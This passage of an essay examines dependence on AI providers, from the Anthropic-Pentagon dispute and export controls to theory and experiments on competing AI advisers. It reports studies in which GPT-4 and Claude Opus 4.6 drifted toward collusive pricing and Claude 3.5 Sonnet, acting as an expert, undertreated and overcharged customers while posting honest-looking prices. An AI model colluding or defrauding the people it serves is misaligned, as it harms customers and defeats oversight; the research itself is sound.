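The protests worked fast, probably because subscribers pay by the month and could leave at the end of any month. But users gained no right to keep the model. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did so despite further protests. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. At ChatGPT's size that could be several hundred thousand people, but they no longer mattered much to its income. Emerson's remedy of banding together works only if losing the group would hurt the stronger party.

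### A customer with other suppliers: the Pentagon

The US Defense Department should be hard for an AI provider to dominate. In July 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so it had alternatives from the start. For a time, though, Claude was the only one of their models on its classified networks. The department later demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the government refused any such restrictions.

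In February 2026 officials threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to compel its cooperation under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pointed out that these threats contradicted each other because they treated the company as a danger and its product as essential. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out, and the Pentagon announced the designation. Within hours OpenAI said it had agreed to supply models for classified work. It accepted the wording about lawful purposes but said other parts of its agreement preserved similar limits.

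The government could therefore replace its supplier, and the six months give a rough idea of what switching involved. No single firm could dictate how the Pentagon used AI, which is the kind of result Böhm hoped competition would produce. But the limits Anthropic wanted would have protected people who were not its customers. When a buyer can replace any supplier that sets conditions, the buyer keeps control, and the people it might watch or attack have to rely on the law for protection.

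Courts have disagreed about the designation, which was made in two versions under different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one version was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In effect, a very powerful customer persuaded a court that a supplier's continuing control over its product gives it power over the buyer. Anthropic had denied in a court filing that it could alter or switch off a model already running on military systems. On 13 October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full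 appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

Few customers could have done what the Pentagon did. An ordinary company that dislikes its provider's terms can only take its own business elsewhere. The Pentagon's contract was small beside Anthropic's revenue, which the company put at $14 billion a year in February 2026, so losing it would not have hurt Anthropic much. But the designation bars defence contractors from using Anthropic's products for Defense Department work, as Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) explains. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the dispute as one of Washington's attempts to regain control of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, through economic coercion.

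### A government with power over the rivals: Fable 5

By June 2026, the US government was treating Anthropic as too dangerous for government use and its best models as too dangerous for foreigners, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) observed. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports. The trade press has since cited the models' suspension as a warning about relying on one vendor. Dunham (2026), in *The case for keeping your AI options open*, writes that the department ordered Anthropic to suspend them for every customer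 in the world, but the order covered only foreign nationals.

Americans lost access too, because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners in the time allowed, which was 90 minutes according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned on 26 June for some American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. Everyone else waited until 1 July, about 19 days after the order.

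Anthropic had released the two models on 9 June, so customers had used them for three days. In Ynetnews' *US move to restrict Anthropic models turns AI race into geopolitical test*, a researcher who had access for a day and a half describes how much it had advanced her work, and complains that users got neither warning nor a timetable. Her loss was real, but hardly anyone can have rebuilt a business around a model in three days, and Anthropic's older models stayed available. The episode is strong evidence that a government can have a model switched off within hours, but much weaker evidence of how much that would harm customers who had come to depend on one.

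A second provider would have helped with most tasks. Anthropic tested the security weaknesses behind the order and found that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. This suggests that customers had substitutes for this sort of work, although Anthropic had an interest in the finding because it was arguing that Fable 5 posed no special danger.

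However, OpenAI limited its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the US government's request, according to news agency reports cited in Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). The restriction began on 26 June, and the Commerce Department cleared the model for public release on 9 July, according to Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (2026). For several days, ordinary customers could get neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's latest model. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economic research organisation, warns that the government could cut off future models from OpenAI and Google in the same way. Having two American providers to choose from protects a customer if one raises its prices or goes bankrupt, but adds little protection against an order from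 Washington. Protection against such an order requires a provider under another government, or an open-weight model already running on the customer's own computers.

Customers also had no say in how Fable 5 would return. According to Sobhan, Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity, and he kept the right to reimpose them. Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and passes whatever it blocks to an older model, which made the product slightly worse for some programmers than it was before the controls.

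Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside, partly on the ground that the department had exceeded its powers. Mayer Brown considers the department's reasoning novel, because its published advice had long been that using software remotely over the cloud is not an export. According to S&P Global, a Commerce undersecretary defended the order to members of Congress as the product of the department's own evaluation of the risks. Lawsuits are a slow form of voice, and the controls ended before this one could have done much for anyone who needed the model in June.

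### What Britain would lose

Michael Pelosi, who runs the Canadian business of the AI company Cohere, has compared buying AI to hiring a professional to renovate a house. The arrangement is comfortable for an owner who could do the work alone. In remarks that Dunham reports, Pelosi asked his audience to imagine owners who could never do it themselves and had only three or four professionals in the world to choose from. Cohere competes with Anthropic and gains from worries about dependence, and its own practice of using both open and closed models would still leave the owner dependent on AI. The comparison still applies to the bottom rows of the table, where having several providers is no longer enough to protect the customer.

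The British government has asked for something like the figure in those rows for a whole country. In August 2026, prompted by Fable 5, the Cabinet Office told the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade to assess urgently how losing access to frontier models would affect Britain's economy and security. Officials expected to finish within weeks. Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone’s Problem* (2026) summarises the story, which the *Financial Times* broke. A month earlier, the House of Commons science committee had cited the restrictions on both Anthropic and OpenAI and found that the government had no coherent strategy for technological sovereignty. Grove's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* reports that the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, doubted that Britain could secure reliable access by relying on its scientific strengths.

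A country can also lose access without any order against it. In September the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had not offered access to Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models. *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) argues that the institute's earlier access had always depended on the goodwill of American companies and, officials now suspect, of the US government. Britain's skilled testers had made it useful to the companies, which is another of Emerson's remedies, but that usefulness gave it no right to the next model.

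The size of the loss depends heavily on which models officials assume will become unavailable. If one company's newest model disappears, British firms can use its older models or a rival's. If all American models disappear, they can turn to Chinese or European ones, some of which they can download in advance. Losing every AI model at once would do far more damage but is much less likely. If officials estimate only the damage from losing every model, they will exaggerate the danger of a dispute with Washington, but they will learn almost nothing about dependence on AI as a class if they consider only the loss of one company's newest model.

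The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) points out that both attackers and defenders of computer networks increasingly use frontier AI. If British defenders lost a model that attackers could still use, Britain would be worse off than if nobody had it. How well Britain could manage without a model therefore depends partly on what others still have.

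Any such figure will also go out of date. Most British offices cut off from AI in 2026 could go back to the methods they used in 2022, because many of the people who used them still work there. If those people retire and nobody replaces their skills, the same interruption in 2036 would cost much more, even if the number of AI providers had doubled by then.

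## Can several AI advisers with different aims add up to good advice?

Competition may help even a customer who never switches, if rivals give each other reasons to be honest. Suppose first that a doctor has only one AI adviser, which serves the maker of a drug. The drug is right for 30 patients in every 100, but the doctor cannot tell which 30. Without advice, she prescribes it to nobody and is right about 70 patients. The adviser knows who needs the drug but wants as many prescriptions as possible, so it recommends the drug to those 30 patients and to 30 others. Each patient with a recommendation has an even chance of needing the drug, which is just enough for the doctor to prescribe it. She is right about 30 of these 60 patients and all 40 of the rest, for a total of 70, the same as without advice.

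Her decisions are no better than before, but prescriptions have gone from 0 to 60. This happens even if she knows exactly how the adviser chooses. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) study an adviser of this kind that answers a list of yes-or-no questions and wants the user to say yes as often as possible. They prove that the user gains nothing from the advice if the questions are unrelated. If the answers are linked, the user can gain something, but the expected number of correct answers rises by at most half.

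### Aims that cancel out

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* whether several advisers could do better than this lone one, even if each is just as biased. Their user, Alice, has to choose an action without knowing all the facts that determine which is best. The providers know more than she does, and each has its own preferences about what she should do. Each commits in advance to a conversation rule, which settles how its model will respond to anything she says. A firm does roughly this when it trains and releases a model. Alice then finds out how the models behave, talks to them and acts.

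Let u(a, y) be the value to Alice of action a when the facts are y, and let U₁ to Uₖ be the values to the k providers, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The market alignment condition holds with error ε if there are weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every possible set of facts. Some weighted average of the providers' aims must therefore match the user's aims to within ε, after adding or subtracting a fixed amount. No single provider has to be close to the user, and nobody has to know the weights.

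The paper's main example is a doctor who consults several medical models, each sponsored by a different drug company. These providers all prefer better treatments, other things being equal, but each also favours its own drug. Suppose drug A is worth 0.6 to a patient and drug B is worth 0.5. If each provider adds 0.2 for its own drug, A's provider values A at 0.8 and B at 0.5, while B's provider values A at 0.6 and B at 0.7, and so would rather sell the worse drug. The average of the two providers' values is 0.7 for A and 0.6 for B, so subtracting 0.1 from each gives exactly the patient's benefit.

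### What the theorems guarantee

Collina and colleagues prove three main results about equilibria, meaning situations in which no provider could do better by changing its conversation rule alone.

In one version, Alice consults every provider before she acts. The theorem assumes that a single, perfectly aligned adviser could lead her to her best action, for example by telling her everything it knows. If the market alignment condition also holds, in every equilibrium she does as well as she would with that adviser, to within 2ε.

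In the proof, any provider could switch to the perfect adviser's rule. In equilibrium, no provider would gain by switching, so the switch would not raise any weighted average of their aims. One such average matches Alice's own aim to within ε, so the switch could improve her result by at most 2ε. She is therefore already doing nearly as well as she could. In the medical example, whenever the doctor is about to prescribe the worse drug, the maker of the better one gains by telling her.

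Another theorem relaxes the assumption that advice can lead Alice to exactly the right action. It instead assumes that she honestly reports her beliefs in every round and chooses better actions more often than worse ones, but not always. It also requires her information and the providers' information to be substitutes, meaning that each is worth less to someone who already has the other. She then gets close to the best result possible with everyone's information combined, minus allowances for ε, for errors in her beliefs and for the randomness of her choices. The allowance for errors in her beliefs shrinks very slowly. With two actions and a 10% chance that the conversation fails to converge, the main term in its formula falls to 0.1 only after about 60 trillion rounds. Real conversations may converge much faster than this worst case, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

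In the version closest to an ordinary purchase, Alice tests all the models and then uses only the best one, as a hospital might run a trial before signing a contract. The market alignment condition is then enough by itself to again get her within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned adviser would give her. But she must be able to measure how well each model serves her, which is hard for customers who cannot judge the quality of what they buy.

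The providers must also take account of one another. Collina and colleagues describe a judge who scores 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, in a case where the defendant is guilty with probability two thirds. She has two advisers, a prosecutor who wants convictions and a defence lawyer who wants acquittals, and their payoffs add up exactly to hers. If each plans as if it were the only adviser, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway, and the defence makes half of the guilty cases look the same as the innocent ones. The judge then averages 5/3, the same as she would get by convicting everyone without advice. When the advisers respond to each other, the theorem applies and she gets the full 2.

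### Experiments with models and survey answers

Most of the paper's experiments test whether the market alignment condition is realistic. For ETHICS, a collection of short moral scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini scored 1,000 cases as an "everyday person", and these scores stood in for the user's values. The same model then scored the cases again under 100 rewordings of the instruction, which represented 100 imperfectly aligned providers. The best non-negative combination of these 100 sets of scores had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single set. For MovieLens, a database of film ratings, the user's values were the average ratings of real people, and the reduction was about 75%.

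Simply averaging the providers worked badly, and on MovieLens it was worse than using the best single provider. The best combinations gave nonzero weight to only about 18 of the 100 providers on ETHICS and 26 on MovieLens. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which require only that good weights exist, but a user who asks several models and averages their answers should not expect the same benefit.

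One model with 100 different instructions is a poor substitute for 100 firms. The test on OpinionQA, a set of American survey questions, is more realistic because it compares nine separate language models with individual human respondents. The best non-negative combination of models again came closer to people's answers than the best single model, and the fit generally improved as the researchers added models. But all these tests measure average error, while the theorems require the error to be small for every action and every set of facts. A combination that fits well on average can still be badly wrong about the decision that matters most to a patient.

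Collina and colleagues also simulated the competition, with up to six providers. In each round, a provider that Alice had not chosen could offer her a better deal if it would gain from doing so. Her result was never below the theoretical guarantee and often well above it. In most cases, adding a second provider improved her result the most, which is encouraging for markets with few firms. But the simulated providers were tables of payoffs rather than AI models, and the simulation computed their best responses exactly.

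### One model for everybody

Real providers serve many people who want different things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to this case and finds that the outcome depends largely on whether a provider can treat users differently. If it can, providers compete separately for each user, and this competition protects all users if a version of the condition holds for each one.

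If each provider must offer the same model to everyone, all users can end up with useless advice. Suppose there are two users, and the first of two providers wants to inform one of them but wants even more to keep the other uninformed. Since it cannot tell one without telling the other, it tells neither. The second provider has the opposite preferences, so it also stays silent, and neither provider gains by speaking up. A stronger condition rules this out by requiring each provider's aims to be close to a non-negative combination of the users' aims.

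The researchers tested both conditions on OpinionQA, with demographic groups as the users. The weaker condition fitted better as more models were added, but it fitted some groups less well than others. Among political groups, people who called themselves very conservative were consistently the hardest to match. The stronger condition depended heavily on having more than one provider. With only one, the error in the guarantee for the worst-served group was multiplied by about 7 with the best model and by more than 10,000 with the worst model. Adding one or two models reduced this factor enormously.

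A copy of an open-weight model on the customer's own computer protects against withdrawal, but the paper counts open-weight models among those that treat every user alike, so they lack the stronger guarantee. A provider that personalises its advice has to know the user, and the record it keeps makes the provider harder to leave.

### An interest that all providers share

The drug companies' biases cancel because a sale for one is a lost sale for another. Collina and colleagues say their condition requires the misaligned parts of the providers' aims to be roughly zero-sum under some non-negative weighting. They do not discuss what happens if every provider also gains when the user keeps relying on AI, but the answer follows from their formula.

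Let R be 1 if an action keeps the user reliant on AI and 0 if it does not. Write each provider's aim as

Uᵢ = u + dᵢ + sᵢR,

where dᵢ is whatever else the provider wants and sᵢ is its gain from the user's reliance, over and above any benefit to the user. The weighted average of the providers' aims is then

u + (w₁d₁ + … + wₖdₖ) + (w₁s₁ + … + wₖsₖ)R.

The terms in d can cancel, as they do for the drug companies, but the terms in s cannot. If every sᵢ is positive and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, the coefficient of R is at least the smallest sᵢ. Adding a constant does not help, because the bias affects only some actions.

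Suppose a doctor can keep asking AI for diagnoses, which is worth 0.60 to her over the long run, or spend time learning to make them herself, which is worth 0.65. If every provider adds 0.10 for continued reliance, each values asking at 0.70 and learning at 0.65. Any weighted average of the providers' values gives the same two numbers, however many providers there are. The doctor would be better off learning, but no provider gains by telling her so. The smallest possible ε is 0.05, so the theorems allow her to lose up to 0.10.

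An AI firm that gains only from its own customers has good reason to warn people against depending on a competitor, as Cohere did when it warned about a world with three or four suppliers. Competition can therefore expose dependence on a particular provider. But all AI firms may benefit from reliance on AI in general, for example if hospitals stop training radiologists or regulators come to assume that every clinic uses AI, and none of them has an obvious reason to object.

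At least two things could weaken this argument. First, the providers in the model care about what the user does, but not about whether she chooses them. Customers pay real firms, so a firm might win business by giving honest advice about when AI is unnecessary, much as a good mechanic keeps customers by turning down needless repairs. This works better when the customer will still need the firm for other things. Second, the market may include someone with a negative s, who gains when people rely less on AI, such as a medical school or a human provider that competes with AI for the same work. The human provider would like the customer to depend on human providers instead, but its bias still runs opposite to that of the AI providers, as the formula requires.

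### How different the models of rival firms are

Collina and colleagues suggest that the condition can also be satisfied if every firm tries to serve the user but misses in its own random direction, because the misses average out. Their formula for this case assumes that the misses are independent. With 10 possible actions and 10 possible states of the world, it takes 415 models to be 95% sure that ε is at most 0.1. There will not be 415 independent developers of leading models, and adding more models will not remove any error they share.

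*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake. On a set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another set, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others and would also attract people answering independently.

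More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Among the 71 models, sharing a developer raised the rate of agreement by only about 2 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. Kim and colleagues note that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds this pattern among more capable models. "Oversight" here means using one model to check another. In Kim and colleagues' own tests, models acting as judges overrated weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves.

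They also simulated hiring. Each firm used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm picked a language model at random, about 20% got none. Some of them were presumably poor candidates, since all the firms were filling the same job, but an applicant whom the models wrongly rejected had few other chances of an interview.

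Newer measurements point the same way. *Hidden Clones* (2026) estimates that 17 models that interpret images, from eight model families, are worth only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models on a software-classification task are worth about 1.6 independent evaluations. The second figure overstates the problem because its method counts all agreement as dependence. Five models that were always right would always agree, so the method would count them as one.

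Buying AI products from different companies does not guarantee that they will make different mistakes. In a small fact-checking experiment, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the errors of a model from Google's Gemma family and a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. A second stage of checking helped most when its errors differed most from those of the model it replaced. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how models behave instead of counting their providers. A hospital, for example, could test two products on the same few hundred old scans and compare which cases each gets wrong.

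It is less clear how uniform models are when a question has no single right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that different models give strikingly similar replies to open-ended requests. In its best-known example, their metaphors about time fell into just two groups. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the data and found no such split. The original study had compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to differ more. Some similarity remained under a stricter comparison, and changing the instructions reliably made the answers more varied. The 2026 paper leaves open whether the hivemind is real.

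Two firms with opposite aims may still have models that misread the same scan. The market alignment condition concerns the firms' aims, so it might hold perfectly even in this case. But the theorems compare Alice's result with the one she would get from an honest adviser who has the same information as the providers. If all the models misread a scan, competition can at best give her an honest report of that misreading.

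### High prices without an agreement

The theorems also assume that providers choose their conversation rules once. Firms that face each other repeatedly can learn not to compete, and pricing software offers the clearest evidence that AI systems can too. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues had simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market, each using trial and error to maximise its own profit. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices.

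With two sellers, the programs earned about 85% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made over ordinary competition. The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and over the next several rounds both prices returned to about their earlier levels. The programs had learned to punish undercutting, which makes it unprofitable. Their share of the extra monopoly profit fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

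These programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, more than any real shop could run. Language models need less time. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), had GPT-4 set prices in a similar market, and within 300 rounds it was charging well above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of its instructions, none of which mentioned collusion, greatly affected how high the prices went. In 2026 the testing company Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6, told to make as much money as it could from a simulated vending machine, proposed common prices to the rival models.

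There is also some evidence from real markets. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations. Where only two stations competed, margins increased if both appeared to have adopted pricing software, but not if just one had. The researchers had to infer which stations used the software from sudden changes in their pricing.

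None of these studies is about advice. Rivals can easily observe and match prices, but a firm may not notice for months that a competitor's model has become more candid. Still, the same mechanism could apply to advice. In Collina and colleagues' proof, bad advice cannot last because some provider gains by offering better advice. That provider may not do so if it expects its rivals to retaliate and leave it worse off in the long run. Collina and colleagues assume that providers commit to a fixed model, and they acknowledge that AI agents which remember and adapt may need a different theory.

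### Many narrow services instead of a few general ones

The engineer Eric Drexler has long argued that people can prevent AI systems from colluding by choosing how to use them. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a future in which advanced AI consists of many services, each with a limited task, instead of a single agent with goals of its own. One service might design a treatment plan, others look for flaws in it, and another estimate its cost, and a person would make the final choice. Even if some services were untrustworthy, the user could use them to check one another.

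Drexler points out that collusion among such services would be fragile. It becomes harder as the number of participants grows, as their knowledge and tasks diverge, and when they cannot communicate freely or expect to interact again. The pricing programs operated under nearly the opposite conditions. They were few, had the same task, could observe each other's every move, and played the same game indefinitely. A hospital could apply Drexler's advice by having one model check another's scan reports. It would withhold the author model's name, start the checker afresh with each case, and score it on the errors it finds.

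These precautions work against coordination, but not against mistakes that models share. A checker that has never communicated with the model it checks can still overlook the same tumour. This is a bigger problem for Drexler's proposal now than it was in 2019, because a designer, a critic and a cost estimator may all be the same general model with different instructions. The user then gets much less protection than the same number of independent models would provide.

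Specialised systems may have a further advantage if they learn from different people. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a population in which everyone starts with an imperfect estimate of some fact and repeatedly averages it with the estimates of people they listen to. An AI aggregator forms a weighted average of what people believe, people partly adopt its output, and it then trains on their new beliefs. If it updates too quickly, it learns mostly from opinions it helped create, and no choice of training weights reliably improves on having no aggregator.

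Acemoglu and colleagues then consider two groups that each know about a different topic, say farmers who know about soil and fishers who know about tides. A local aggregator for soil learns only from the farmers, who also rely on it more than the fishers do. A local aggregator for tides has the same relationship with the fishers. With these aggregators, people end up closer to the truth on both topics than they would with none. A single global aggregator uses the same training weights for both topics, but accuracy on soil requires giving weight to the farmers and accuracy on tides requires giving it to the fishers, so no one set of weights works for both. Replacing the local aggregators with a global one provably makes learning worse on at least one topic.

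The result depends on the global system giving each group the same weight on every topic. A large language model can learn to give farmers more weight on questions about soil, and to the extent that it does, its weakness is smaller than the theorem implies. The theorem also covers only a single global aggregator, and *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* leaves the case of several competing ones to future research. If those competitors learned from different people, they might preserve some of the variety that local aggregators provide. If they all train on much the same text, and increasingly on text that other models wrote, five of them could behave much like a single aggregator.

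## What happens in markets where customers cannot judge the service, and experts are human or AI?

Competition protects a customer who can test several providers and measure how well each serves her, but many customers cannot do this. A patient who recovers after an operation may never learn whether she needed it. Economists call such a service a credence good, a term Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973. The buyer cannot judge its quality or necessity, even after buying it, and has to trust the expert.

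*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes three kinds of fraud. Undertreatment is work that does not solve the problem, such as a repair that leaves the car broken. Overtreatment solves the problem with more work than it needs. Overcharging is billing for work the expert never did, such as replacing a filter when the old one is still in the car. An AI provider could undertreat by answering a hard question with a small, cheap model, overtreat by running a large model on an easy question, or overcharge by running the small model and billing for the large one.

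Customers who know more seem to fare better. Dulleck and colleagues cite Swiss figures showing that the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family.

### A market with four experts

Dulleck and colleagues built a small market to study these frauds, and in 2025 the economist Alexander Erlei used a version of it to compare human and AI experts. Four experts compete for four customers. Each customer has a problem that is equally likely to be big or small, but the customer doesn't know which. Solving it is worth 10 to the customer. The expert can diagnose the problem perfectly at no cost and then chooses between two treatments. The small treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while the big one costs 6 and solves both kinds. Each expert posts a price for each treatment, in whole numbers. Customers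 see all the prices, then either pick an expert or stay out of the market and get 1.6. Those who pick an expert must pay the bill even if the problem remains.

Suppose that nothing restrains the experts and they care only about money. An expert then earns most by giving everyone the small treatment and charging for the big one. Customers who foresee this look only at the price of the big treatment, p. The small treatment solves half of their problems, so a customer expects

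0.5 × 10 − p = 5 − p.

This beats staying out only if p is 3 or less. The expert earns p − 2, so competition pushes the price down to 3, the lowest whole number that leaves a profit. The customer's expected payoff is 2 and the expert earns 1, for a total of 3.

If experts gave everyone the right treatment, their average cost would be 4 and each sale would create a gain of 10 − 4 = 6. Half of that gain is lost because big problems go unsolved. An honest expert cannot easily fix this by competing, because they must charge more than their average cost of 4, and customers cannot tell their offer from a cheat's offer at the same price.

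Two safeguards could help. Under verifiability, customers can see which treatment they received, so the expert must charge the price posted for it. An expert who posts prices of 3 and 7 earns 1 on either treatment, so has no reason to choose the wrong one. Under liability, the expert must solve the problem but may still charge everyone the higher price. Because the average cost is 4, competition brings that price down to 5.

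| Safeguard | Predicted price | Big problems | Customer expects | Expert expects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Unsolved | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Verifiability | 3 (small) or 7 (big) | Solved | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Liability | 5 | Solved | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Experts earn 1 in every row because competition removes the rest of their profit. Competition alone does not get big problems solved.

### What students did in the laboratory

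Dulleck and colleagues tested the theory on 936 students, who played 16 rounds. Unlike in Erlei's version, sellers without customers also received 1.6. Without safeguards, letting customers choose among four sellers instead of assigning them one at random lowered the average price they paid from 7.08 to 5.35. But sellers undertreated 73% of the big problems they took on and overcharged in 79% of the cases where they could. The market achieved only 13% of the possible gains from trade, no better than without competition.

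With liability and competition, it achieved 92%, and the average price was 5.42, hardly more than without liability. This is probably the most a liability rule could do, because the software prevented sellers from undertreating anyone. A court can act only afterwards. Dulleck and colleagues point out that a court may be unable to establish whether a treatment worked (nobody can prove the absence of pain) or whether the customer's own behaviour caused the failure.

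Verifiability did much worse than theory predicts, achieving 34% with competition. Sellers seldom posted prices with equal margins, and even those who did often chose the wrong treatment. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that some sellers cared about how their earnings compared with the customer's, and were willing to hurt a customer who would otherwise earn more than they did.

Reputation also did little. When customers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds, undertreatment under competition fell only from 73% to 64%, and the market achieved just 14% of the possible gains. Customers knew only their own history with each seller, and those with small problems could not discover that a seller would have undertreated a big one.

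### Human and AI experts compared

Erlei recruited about 300 experts and 300 customers online in the United States. They played one round under each rule with different partners, so nobody could build a reputation. These experts were much more honest than theory predicts. Only 15 to 20% overcharged, although about 30% intended to cheat at least one of their four potential customers.

Several things could explain the large difference between Erlei's experts and the students. The students played 16 rounds and undertreated more as they gained experience, while Erlei's experts had no chance to learn that cheating paid. The samples and the payments also differed. Erlei did find honesty among human experts, but the earlier results show that customers cannot count on it in a market.

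Erlei then used copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024, as both customers and experts. Some AI experts had no stated objective, while others were told to maximise their own payoff, to be fair to the customer, or to maximise the total payoff of both. He ran 40 markets for each combination of safeguard and objective. Without liability, no AI customer hired an expert. Customers were right to avoid experts that maximised their own payoff or had no stated objective, since both usually cheated. But they could not see the objectives, so they also avoided experts that would have treated them honestly. With liability, every customer hired an expert and the group reached the full total of 24, although prices were well above the competitive price of 5.

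The model's behaviour without a stated objective is weak evidence of how it would treat a patient. The instructions called the two sides "Player A" and "Player B" and told the model to find a strategy for the game, and this wording may itself encourage a model to exploit the other player.

In the third market, human customers faced AI experts that maximised the payoff of a human owner. Some experts had only the instructions, while others also received 300 records from either the human market or simulated AI markets. Each of the three versions had at least 200 customers. The table compares how many customers hired an expert and what share of the group's income went to the experts. This income includes the 1.6 earned by each customer who did not hire an expert.

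| Experts | Hired, no safeguards | Experts' share | Hired, liability | Experts' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66% | 30% | 78% | 34% |
| AI with instructions only | 44% | 59% | 78% | 62% |
| AI with human market data | 47% | Over 100% | 77% | 62% |
| AI with simulated market data | 50% | Over 100% | 77% | 31% |

A share above 100% means the customers as a group lost money. Without safeguards, the AI with instructions only charged 5 and gave everyone the small treatment. Its customers therefore had an expected payoff of 5 − 5 = 0, so the people who stayed away were right.

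Liability removed the difference in trust, but the customers' share of the gains still depended on the AI version. Two of the three versions charged 8, the highest price at which a customer is still better off buying than staying out. The third charged 6, and its customers kept most of the income. All four AI experts in each market were copies of one model with the same prices, so every seller made the same offer. The data that a provider gives its model can therefore make a large difference to customers.

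The result under verifiability was more worrying. The AI with human market data posted prices of 4 and 8, which gave it the same margin on either treatment, and 67% of customers hired it, about the same as for human experts. It still gave everyone the small treatment, even though this earned it nothing extra. Customers relied on equal margins as a sign of honest incentives, but the margins did not predict this model's behaviour.

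### When human experts delegate to an AI

In Erlei's fourth market, human experts could let Claude set their prices and choose their treatments, and a large majority did so under every rule. In one version, the AI always maximised the expert's payoff. In another, the expert could choose the AI's objective, which raised the share who delegated by 6 to 9 percentage points. Those who delegated in this version most often chose to maximise their own payoff or the total payoff, while a fifth chose fairness. A small majority chose an objective that took the customer into account.

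About 600 customers then chose among these experts. They could always see who had delegated, but only some of them could see the AI's objective. The effect of disclosure without other safeguards depended on what there was to disclose:

- Where experts had chosen the objective, disclosure raised the share of customers who hired someone from 66% to 80%. The market's income rose from 52% to 74% of the maximum, and most of the gain went to customers.
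- Where every AI maximised the expert's payoff, disclosure reduced hiring from 70% to 56%. Customers earned more on average because fewer of them walked into a bad deal.

The selfish AI attracted more customers when objectives were hidden, because it posted the lowest prices. Where experts had chosen the AI's objective, the selfish AI's share of customers was 53% when they could not see the objective and 11% when they could. The share for the AI that maximised the total rose from 20% to 58% when objectives were visible. Experts earned the most when every AI was selfish and customers did not know it. In that case, the average customer got 1.2, less than the 1.6 available for staying out of the market.

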